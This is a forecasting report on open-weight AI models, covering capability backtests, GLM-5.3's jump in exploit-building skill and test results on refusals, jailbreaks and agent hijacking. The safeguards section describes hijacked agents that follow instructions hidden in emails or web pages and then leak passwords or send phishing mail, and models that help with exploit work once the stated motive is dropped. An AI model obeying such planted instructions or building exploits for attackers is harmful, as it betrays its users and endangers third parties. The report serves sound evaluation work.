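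On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%. Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. The model had ten attempts at each exercise, which inflates its score, but hacking skill still seems to have grown faster than predicted. The team had warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer, and those gains may partly explain the difference.

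The third benchmark, RE-Bench, tests AI research tasks. The forecast was that models would match human experts on it around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval reflects the forecast's uncertainty, but it is too wide to be useful for planning.

The forecasts were about as accurate as the backtest suggested they would be, with errors of roughly five to ten points for the best tools. That is accurate enough to predict that software agents will improve greatly within a year, but not whether one developer's next model will pass a particular danger threshold.

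### A backtest on DeepSeek

DeepSeek has one of the longest records of any open-weight developer. The index scores below come from Epoch AI, as do most of the compute estimates, which are from an earlier table. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Release | Date | Reasoning model? | Index score | Compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | No | 124.6 | 1.0 |
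| V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 | 3.3 |
| R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 | 3.5 |
| V3 update | March 2025 | No | 137.1 | 3.3 |
| R1 update | May 2025 | Yes | 142.0 | 4.0 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Yes | 145.0 | 4.2 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 146.5 | 4.2 |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | Yes | 149.2 | 9.7 |
| V4 Flash update | July 2026 | Yes | 154.4 | about 2.5 |

The last compute figure is 6 × 13 billion active parameters × 32 trillion tokens. The table leaves out DeepSeek's early coding models and V3.1, whose score in the earlier edition of the index was very uncertain. It also stops before the August update of V4 Pro that NVIDIA lists.

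The test is to hide the last release, fit each method to the others and predict the hidden score. A method can easily look better than it is on a single test, so the next table also shows what each method would have predicted for V4 Pro from the seven releases before it. The table also includes a simpler rule that ignores DeepSeek's own scores and uses the score of the best closed model from seven months earlier. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The figures in brackets convert each error to months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, and the errors are calculated from unrounded scores.

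| Method | V4 Pro (scored 149.2) | V4 Flash update (scored 154.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 146.5, too low by 2.8 (2.4 months) | 149.2, too low by 5.1 (4.4 months) |
| Trend, all earlier releases | 153.2, too high by 4.0 (3.4 months) | 154.8, too high by 0.4 (0.4 months) |
| Trend, reasoning models only | 149.5, too high by 0.2 (0.2 months) | 151.4, too low by 2.9 (2.5 months) |
| Training compute | 153.6, too high by 4.3 (3.7 months) | 135.5, too low by 18.9 (16 months) |
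| Best closed model seven months earlier | 150.0, too high by 0.8 (0.7 months) | 155.1, too high by 0.7 (0.6 months) |

In April, the trend line through the reasoning models was almost exactly right and the line through all releases was badly off. In July it was the other way round. There were good arguments for either line beforehand. The line through all releases uses more data, but the jump of 6.6 points between V3 and R1 in under a month makes it steep. Leaving out the non-reasoning models removes the jump, but only five releases remain.

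Those five releases all lie within a third of a point of their line. The next model was about nine times as far from the line as any of them, though the chart in June 2026 would have seemed to justify a confident forecast. With so few points, a close fit is poor evidence that the line will continue, so a forecaster should base the margin of error on the errors of past predictions rather than on the line's fit.

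Compute was the worst predictor, even though the compute figures only became available with the release, too late for a real forecast. V4 Pro used 2.3 times as much compute as V3.2 and scored less than three points higher. The V4 Flash update used less compute than V3 and scored 21 points higher. Compute mattered greatly when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, but DeepSeek has since found other ways to improve them. These estimates also leave out most of the compute used for post-training, which seems to have produced much of the recent improvement.

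The lag rule was the most accurate, with errors smaller than Epoch's own margin of about two points either way. A lag of six months instead of seven would also have worked, with errors of 1.1 and 0.7. Six months is close to DeepSeek's own average before V4 Pro, when its releases came just under six months after the first closed model with at least the same score. But a lag of four months, Epoch AI's average for the best open-weight models since January 2026, would have given forecasts 5.8 and 4.2 points too high, because DeepSeek was not the leading open-weight developer in April 2026. Using the lag rule therefore also requires the developer's track record, to estimate how far it usually is behind the frontier.

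That distance also varies. By the same measure, DeepSeek was one month behind with R1 and eight and a half months behind with V4 Pro. Someone who took R1's lag as typical would have expected V4 Pro to score over 158.

Two predictions for one company are too few to show which method is best. A cautious forecaster could average the lag rule with the two trend lines and allow about four points either way. The average would have missed by 1.7 and 0.6 points in the two cases. Around V4 Pro's score, this wide band would run from roughly the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to that of Gemini 3 Pro in November.

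### What carries over from one release to the next

A developer's earlier releases predict a new model's broad knowledge and reasoning better than its other capabilities. Broad knowledge and reasoning come largely from the base model, and a developer that has good training text and a reliable training method will use them again. These capabilities also make up most of what a general index measures, and an average score is easier to predict than the individual scores in it. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) could use compute to predict models' combined performance on a large collection of tasks, but not their performance on individual tasks.

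Developers also tend to keep the same architecture, the basic design of the network, across releases. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) calls V4 DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3, sixteen months earlier. This continuity helps in predicting what hardware a model will need, but is little help in predicting its capability, since DeepSeek gained 13 points between V3 and V3.2 without a new architecture. A new architecture can abruptly change how much computation a model needs to run. With very long inputs, V4 Flash needs a tenth of the computation that V3.2 did, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

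Prices are fairly predictable for a similar reason. The July update of DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost the same as the April version. But a forecaster can't tell from DeepSeek's record whether its models will remain much cheaper than the competition. On the day of the update, OpenAI cut the price of its comparable GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that DeepSeek's model still cost about 60% less per task, but OpenAI's cut had reduced its advantage.

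Earlier releases are a poor guide to particular skills, especially long tasks with tools. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on a university's mathematics competition but trailed it by more than 30 points on both CAISI's software test PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Nobody could have predicted those three results from one general score. Results also depend on which tools the model is given. Better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's software score without any change to the model.

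Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which was released about two months earlier. A forecast of hacking skill based on general capability therefore needs a much wider margin than the forecast of general capability itself. Most of the extra width should be on the high side, because developers are now training their models specifically for software work and long tasks, which use many of the same abilities as hacking.

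### Why track records mislead

One problem is a shortage of data. Even DeepSeek, one of the easier developers to study, has only nine scored releases in 27 months. Two of those are needed to fit a trend line, so they can't be used to test it, and some of the releases are updates of others, so they aren't independent evidence. The method can't be applied to a new company, which has no earlier releases, and it is less useful for a company that has changed direction, because its earlier releases reflect a different approach.

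Post-training varies more between releases than the base model does. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and changed mainly the post-training. Artificial Analysis found that the July update of V4 Flash had the same architecture as the April version but scored ten points higher on the firm's index, six points ahead of the much larger V4 Pro. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the update as a fine-tune. NVIDIA's description of V4 Pro says that DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each subject, such as mathematics, programming or tool use, and then merged them into one model. A company that works this way can improve one specialist without changing the others. A new round of post-training can take much less time than a new base model, and outsiders see the result only when the model comes out.

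Developers also learn from each other's models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek has done this openly with its own models, for instance by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of also training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If an open-weight developer relies on closed models in this way, its next score depends partly on how good those models are and how well their owners prevent distillation. A forecaster who looks only at the developer's earlier releases would miss both factors. This could help explain why the lag rule beat DeepSeek's own trend. But published research and competition for the same customers would also make companies' models improve together, so the rule's success is weak evidence of distillation.

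Finally, a developer may tune its models to well-known benchmarks. Tuning that inflates every score by five points leaves the trend unchanged, but the trend becomes misleading if the inflation changes from one release to the next. For example, a developer under pressure after a disappointing release might put more effort into the tests that journalists quote, and its scores would then rise without the model being any better at real work. A track record is therefore most useful when it comes from independent testers, especially if some of their questions have never been published.

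## Releases that broke their developer's pattern

A developer's record is least useful when its next model is very different from the last one, and these are often the releases people most need to prepare for. The most important recent case is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was a good, ordinary upgrade in most respects but was far better at building exploits than any model Z.ai had released before.

### What Z.ai's record implied

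Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. It had published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had to rely on third-party tests. In early July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3.

These scores include partial credit. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the patch for each one. The model can earn up to 16 marks per flaw, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. A model can therefore score 24% without completing an exploit.

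CAISI's general index offers a rough way to turn GLM-5.2's score into a forecast. Closed models gained about 460 points on that index in the little over eight months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Two months at that pace is about 110 points, enough to multiply the odds by 1.9. That would raise GLM-5.2's score from 24.4%, the figure Z.ai later gave, to about 38%. The forecast is generous because it assumes that Z.ai would improve as fast as the leading closed models did during an unusually fast period.

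GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Because of the partial credit, the score isn't strictly a chance of success, but odds are still a fair way to measure the change:

- GLM-5.2: 24.4 / 75.6 = 0.32
- GLM-5.3: 54.4 / 45.6 = 1.19
- change: 1.19 / 0.32 ≈ 3.7

Multiplying the odds by 3.7 is worth about 227 points on CAISI's scale, roughly twice what the generous forecast allowed.

### A jump in one skill

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. The company wrote in its launch post that "scaling post-training is all we did" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The scores below come from Z.ai's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*. The first three tests cover general work with software and tools, and the last three cover hacking.

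| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 | 88.3% |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 | 67.5% |
| Toolathlon | 59.9% | 73.0% | 1.8 | 76.5% |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 | 32.2% |
| ExploitGym, six hours (building exploits) | 4.5% | 15.0% | 3.7 | 8.1% |

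The odds rose by the same factor on both exploit tests, even though the tests use different tasks and scoring. The ExploitBench result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one test.

A better forecast of GLM-5.3's general ability would not have helped much. On the three general tests, GLM-5.3 was level with Kimi K3 or slightly behind it. Someone who had correctly predicted this in early August and assumed that equal general ability meant equal hacking skill would have forecast K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench. Going from 24.4% to 32.2% multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. The remaining factor of 2.5 was specific to exploits, so the two-step method, which forecasts a general score and predicts the test score from it, would have missed all of it.

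### Independent results

Later tests support the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. When Anthropic counted completed exploits, GLM-5.3 came just behind Claude Mythos Preview, which CAISI had scored at 57.2% in July.

Anthropic also ran a private test in which a model has to take control of a running program. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 managed this on 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed none. Four successes are not many, and if GLM-5.2 had been just as good and had tried the same tasks, all four would still have gone to GLM-5.3 by chance about one time in 16.

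The security firm Irregular runs a harder test of whether a model can carry an attack through many dependent stages. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its suite of attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 also solved none. It often scouted the network or completed an early stage but then failed to build on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model to solve a scenario. GLM-5.3 then solved three of 13. Help Net Security reports that in those three, it got from a single compromised application into internal services, opened alternative routes through the network and coordinated work across several machines.

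The jump also appears in long attacks, but GLM-5.3 remained far behind the best closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve of its own. The scenarios were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Irregular counted a scenario as solved if GLM-5.3 completed it at least once, so its score of three out of 13 may overstate how often an attacker could rely on the model.

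### The forecast that would have worked

The lag rule would have predicted the ExploitBench score of Z.ai's August model to within three points. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models in hacking. With the same lag, the August model would match Mythos Preview, from April, and score about 57%.

By this measure GLM-5.3 hardly broke Z.ai's pattern. Closed models had jumped in April, and Z.ai followed at its usual distance.

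The rule required choosing which closed models to count and how long a lag to assume, and neither choice was at all obvious beforehand. Someone who counted only publicly available closed models would have used GPT-5.5, which CAISI scored at 40.7%, and would have been nearly 14 points too low. AISI put GLM-5.2 seven months behind on long attacks. Counting back seven months from August gives January, before Opus 4.6 came out, which would have implied no progress at all. A careful forecaster in July should probably have given a range of about 30% to 60%, with about a one-in-five chance of a score above 50%. That would have been a useful warning, although 54.4% would still have looked surprising.

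### How unexpected was it?

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the company attributed all the model's gains to artificial practice environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Yet in the model card, Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as emergent and says that it "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew.

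"Emergent" is therefore misleading if it suggests that nobody was aiming at hacking, but it may still fairly describe the exploit results. Z.ai said it had trained the model to find flaws. The model's odds of success rose by a factor of 1.6 on tests of finding flaws and by a factor of 3.7 on tests of exploiting them. The two skills are similar, so practice at one should help with the other, but Z.ai's staff could well have been surprised that the skill the company hadn't named as its goal improved more.

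The claim about speed is also plausible, but only a forecast that Z.ai wrote down before training could confirm it. The company also had something to gain from claiming surprise, because it makes a model sound powerful without making its developer sound reckless.

Outsiders had some warning that post-training alone could do this. In May 2025, DeepSeek updated R1 by improving its post-training while keeping the same base model. In CAISI's tests, R1's score on the Cybench hacking exercises rose from 16.7% to 35.5%, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 87.5% to 89.0%. GLM-5.3 showed a very similar pattern, and CAISI had published the R1 results eight months before Z.ai's announcement.

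There was also an early sign in GLM-5.1, the model before GLM-5.2. dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* tested it on ten private scenarios built from vulnerabilities that the security researchers running the test had found themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it. Ten scenarios can't establish much, but a forecaster who knew of the results had reason to expect more from Z.ai in hacking than its general scores suggested.

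### DeepSeek-R1: a new kind of training

R1 was a surprise when DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. Extending a line through the scores of DeepSeek's V2 and V3 on Epoch AI's index gives about 134 for that date, but R1 scored 139.7. At the frontier's usual pace, that gap is nearly five months of progress. A week after the release, Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value in a day, though investors were reacting to DeepSeek's low costs as much as to R1's ability.

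The line failed because V2 and V3 were not reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI had shown with o1-preview how much a model could gain from training to reason at length. That November, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online and promised an open version. A forecaster who had tried the preview would have known that the line no longer applied, and could have used OpenAI's gain to estimate the size of the jump.

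The surprise was also limited to some subjects. R1 solved 72.6% of the graduate-level science questions in CAISI's tests but only 25.4% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Verified.

### Llama 4: a disappointment hidden by a leaderboard

In early 2025, the obvious forecast was that Llama 4 would return Meta to the top of the open-weight field, because Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had been among the strongest open-weight models and close to the best closed ones. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The forecast seemed right at first, as Maverick immediately ranked second on LMArena.

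However, the version Meta entered on LMArena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers missed it. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its rules did not match what it expected from developers, and it changed the rules. The public version later ranked around thirtieth, below closed models from the year before. Some people also accused Meta of training on test questions, which Meta denied.

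A forecast that Llama 4 would rank in LMArena's top three could have been right or wrong depending on the week it was checked and which version counted. The gap between the two versions also gives a rough idea of how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for one leaderboard.

Outsiders had little evidence to forecast from before the launch. The press reported only a few days ahead that Meta had postponed Llama 4 because it was doing badly at reasoning and mathematics, which should have lowered expectations. An earlier hint was that the best open-weight models had changed during the winter, so after R1 Meta could match its own trend and still disappoint.

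### Kimi K2 Thinking: a modest advance with large headlines

Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of its Kimi K2, on 6 November 2025. Moonshot reported that it beat GPT-5 on some tests of reasoning and web browsing, and commentators compared it to R1. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which came out eleven weeks earlier.

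| CAISI's test | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 36.7% | 50.5% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8% | 56.2% | 1.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3% | 83.8% | 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2% | 93.1% | 2.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6% | 84.3% | 1.5 |

CAISI also ran two tests of general knowledge, on which K2 Thinking gained a point or less. Across all eight tests, the odds rose by about a third on average. That is less than a forecaster would have expected from eleven weeks of progress at the closed frontier's pace, and far less than R1's jump. A forecaster who ignored the headlines and predicted a small step for open-weight models would have been mostly right.

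Moonshot had added reasoning to K2 much as DeepSeek had added it to V3, so it was natural to compare the result with R1. R1 was a leap in January 2025, but other open-weight developers adopted the same training during the year, and by November Moonshot was catching up with them.

A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Forecasting a release's effects requires estimating how many people will use it, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to that.

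### gpt-oss: forecasting without a predecessor

OpenAI's last open-weight language model before gpt-oss was GPT-2, from 2019, which was useless for predicting a 2025 model. Forecasters had to use the record of OpenAI's closed models instead. This worked for general capability, since the larger gpt-oss model was roughly comparable to the closed o4-mini, but it worked less well for particular skills. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss beat DeepSeek V3.1, released the same month, by 49.5% to 40.0% on Cybench but lost to it by 42.6% to 54.8% on software tasks.

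Traders also bet on the model's other features in Manifold's *What will be true of OpenAI's open-weight model?*, a small play-money market. The table scores the market's probabilities from 12 July 2025, about three weeks before the release. OpenAI published two sizes, and the questions about parameters are scored on the larger, which has 117 billion.

| Statement | Probability | True? | Brier score |
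|---|---|---|---|
| It is a reasoning model | 96% | Yes | 0.00 |
| It has at least 20 billion parameters | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| It accepts images | 86% | No | 0.74 |
| It uses only some of its parameters for each token | 84% | Yes | 0.03 |
| A version trained to follow instructions is available | 73% | Yes | 0.07 |
| It has at least 30 billion parameters | 68% | Yes | 0.10 |
| It comes out in August | 68% | Yes | 0.10 |
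| It has an MIT or Apache licence | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| It has at least 70 billion parameters | 53% | Yes | 0.22 |
| All users can reach it on the ChatGPT site | 45% | No | 0.20 |
| It comes out between September and December | 29% | No | 0.08 |
| A base model is available | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| It has at least 300 billion parameters | 14% | No | 0.02 |
| It produces images | 6% | No | 0.00 |
| It comes out in July | 3% | No | 0.00 |

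The average is 0.12, about half the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The market's probability was on the correct side of 50% for 14 of the 15 statements. Several statements overlap, and counting the four on size as one question and the three on timing as another raises the average to 0.14. The timing answers also benefited from news that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release the day before.

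Image input accounts for more than 40% of the total error. OpenAI's main closed models already accepted images, so traders probably assumed that the open model would too, but OpenAI chose to release a text-only model.

The market provides little evidence of how well people could predict capability, because only two of its answers concerned test results. These were a 20% chance of a rating of at least 1400 on LMArena and a 67% chance of beating OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath. The table omits both because the LMArena outcome depends on the date of the ranking and the FrontierMath outcome depends on the settings of the test.

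### Which surprises could people have foreseen?

New training methods caused the two large jumps. Both had visible precedents, but forecasters could not have known how large the gains would be. When a developer keeps its base model and improves the post-training, a forecast is more likely to be far too low than far too high, because the company can keep its old model if the new one is worse. Forecasters should therefore leave more room above the central estimate than below it. Even so, a large gain often does not follow. K2 Thinking also reused its base model and improved only slightly.

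Llama 4 was a riskier project. Meta trained new base models and, for the first time in the Llama series, used a design in which only part of the model processes each token. Such a change can fail in ways outsiders don't see, so a forecast needs a wider margin in both directions. Outsiders often learn of the change only at launch, and before then a report of delays may be their best evidence.

Forecasters could not have predicted from benchmark data that gpt-oss would be text-only, because that was a decision about what to publish. The same is true of the deliberate reductions of hacking skill in late 2026. Forecasters have to treat such choices as separate questions, and the developer's public statements are usually better evidence about them than its models' test scores.

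Forecasters could most easily have avoided the confusion over Llama 4's ranking and the excitement over K2 Thinking. They only had to name the downloadable version and an independent tester in advance, then wait for that tester's result.

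## How far earlier releases predict safeguards and conduct

DeepSeek's capability record covers nine releases on a single scale. Its safety record consists of a few results from testers who used different methods and often measured different things. Other open-weight developers have even less of a record.

### Refusal, manipulation and conduct

"Safe" can mean that a model refuses harmful requests, that outsiders can't trick it, or that it behaves well when working by itself. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so forecasters have to specify which one they are predicting.

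To measure refusal, testers send a model harmful requests without any tricks and grade the answers. CAISI's test for hacking has 30 requests, each with an openly malicious purpose. A model could score perfectly on such a test by refusing everything, so good testers also send it harmless requests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which gathers tests for the EU AI Act's code of practice, includes legitimate security questions that a model ought to answer. The developer Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Beam, its first open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

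Manipulation includes jailbreaks by the user and agent hijacking, in which a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for its user. NIST warns that a hijacked agent may leak the user's data or run malicious code. Testers measure the share of attempts that succeed. CAISI's private hijacking test puts a model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, then tries 31 publicly known attacks. CAISI finds the attack that works best against each model on one set of scenarios, then measures its success rate on another set, so that lucky results on the first set don't inflate the rate.

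A model may resist public attacks only because people wrote those attacks for older models. CAISI therefore also uses an automated system that generates new attacks for each model and records how many it needs to succeed. If each new attack had an independent chance *q* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks works would be 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A low success rate per attempt would therefore give little protection against a persistent attacker. With *q* at 1%, an attacker who tries 100 attacks would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

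Conduct is what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful or tried to trick it. Some tests ask the model questions, such as whether it wants power or would side with other AI systems against the people running it, but its answers are weak evidence of what it would do. Better tests give the model a task and some rules, and a reviewer reads the record of every step it took.

Once a model's weights are public, a person who wants to misuse it can remove its refusals, but a company running it as an agent has good reason to keep its resistance to hijacking. Forecasts of hijacking resistance or conduct therefore remain useful to ordinary users after release.

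### DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as those built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords in a simulated environment.

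CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested. V3.1 came out about three months later, so DeepSeek's safeguards weakened between the two releases even as its general capability improved.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12% for the four American models under jailbreaks. One of the four was the open-weight gpt-oss. If the range covers gpt-oss, a developer can train a good deal of resistance to known jailbreaks into open weights.

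CAISI's later reports on individual models mostly left out safeguards. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and political censorship. K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528. CAISI had added questions since September, so these percentages can't be compared with its earlier ones. The difference between languages is a reason to specify the language when forecasting a model's answers.

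Other testers have partly filled the gap for V4 Pro. *Security Stress Test*, by the nonprofit Far.ai, reports that three kinds of attack got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time, and that the answers were almost as capable as usual. Far.ai used different attacks from CAISI and tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API, whereas CAISI had run the 2025 models from downloaded weights. The rise from 94% to 98% or more is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards got worse, but both results suggest that they were very weak against manipulation.

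UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. The two organizations published no hijacking results for K3.

### Z.ai's mixed results

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 has the fullest set of safeguard results for any of these models. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The automated system needed more attempts to hijack it than the other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, required, but fewer than the closed American models did. This part of the test used one attack goal and one delivery method, and CAISI said only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

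GLM-5.2 also refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the public jailbreak that worked best against it. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got an answer might have gained little from it.

Yet GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it from ExploitBench. Unlike the 30 requests, these tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, so the model seems to have reacted more to the wording than to the work. Security researchers build exploits too, so this isn't clearly a mistake, but it means that a criminal can get help by leaving out the motive.

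In SaferAI's assessment, GLM-5.2 refused no hacking or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI's results agree on hacking but only partly on biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, though still much more often than American ones. The two assessments used different questions, and CAISI's may have sounded more dangerous.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, kept GLM-5.2's pattern of declining openly malicious requests but accepting hacking work given to it as a task. As released, it refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But Help Net Security reports that it refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

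Anthropic's techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards worked at different rates. @IT's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026) rightly warns against combining these into one failure rate, because the conditions differed. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. Anthropic's results don't show whether GLM-5.3 was easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found moderately robust, because Anthropic didn't use CAISI's jailbreaks.

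| Model | Openly harmful requests | Manipulation | Hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | No separate figure | Answered 94% when jailbroken; hijacked 12 times as often as leading US models | No figure |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | No separate figure | Less secure than R1-0528 | No figure |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Not tested by CAISI | Not tested by CAISI | CAISI measured skill only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No separate figure | Gave in to 98–100% of Far.ai's attacks | Refused occasionally in AISI's tests |
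| GLM-5.2 | Refused most | No hijacking by 31 public attacks | Refused 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | No figure | No figure | Safeguards didn't prevent attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | Refused about as often as Anthropic's models | Gave in to 64% and 92% of attempts with two techniques | Refused 0 of 13 |

### Why the figures don't form a series

CAISI reported its 2025 hijacking result as a ratio to American models. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 60% against 5%, or 12% against 1%, which are very different risks for someone running an agent. The 2026 result for GLM-5.2 is a success rate, and the American comparison models had also changed, from the generation of GPT-5 and Opus 4 to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

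In 2026, CAISI also tested the American models with their developers' filters in place and the Chinese models without any filters. This comparison is fair for a company choosing between a closed service and its own copy of GLM-5.2, but it is a poor measure of how well each developer trained its model, since some of the American lead may come from the filters.

Some samples were small too. A model that refused a quarter of all exploit tasks would accept ten out of ten about 6% of the time. GLM-5.2's result therefore rules out frequent refusals on tasks like these, but not occasional ones.

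### Does the ranking persist?

In July 2026, the closed American models ranked first in CAISI's hijacking tests, followed by GLM-5.2, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 below it. CAISI's earlier hijacking results covered only one of the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, so only its position relative to leading American models can be checked over time. DeepSeek trailed those models in both 2025 and 2026.

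Even if the three companies ranked in the same order both times, that would prove little. Three companies can be ranked in six orders, so chance alone would produce the same order one time in six.

GLM-5.2's place shows that a developer's nationality is a poor basis for a forecast. Someone who expected every Chinese open-weight model to be as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's agents would have been too pessimistic about GLM-5.2. Z.ai presented GLM-5.2 as a model for long tasks, in which an agent reads a lot of material that strangers may have written. Customers for such a model want it to resist hijacking, so Z.ai has a commercial reason to work on that resistance.

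Refusing exploit tasks would hurt Z.ai's sales. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched a service with GLM-5.3 that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities. A model that often refused to work on vulnerabilities would be bad at that job. This may be why Z.ai's models kept accepting hacking tasks, so it may help forecasters to consider what a developer is trying to sell as well as how its last model scored.

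### What safety documents reveal

Developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A system card or model card describes one model and may include its test results.

CAISI noted that Z.ai published none of its own results on safeguards or hijacking for GLM-5.2. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model and didn't answer a news site's questions. A forecaster who took this silence as a bad sign would have been right about exploit tasks but wrong about hijacking, where GLM-5.2 did better than the other open-weight models.

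Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" in its announcement and chose a staged release. Axios reports that the company planned to use the delay to test and strengthen its controls. These steps gave defenders some time, but they didn't lead to a model that refused hacking tasks. Z.ai's more careful release process was therefore a poor predictor of whether the model would refuse such tasks.

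Chinese researchers publish detailed work on these dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses five kinds of risk, including hacking and persuasion. But an institute's general assessment is no substitute for a developer's results on the model it is about to release.

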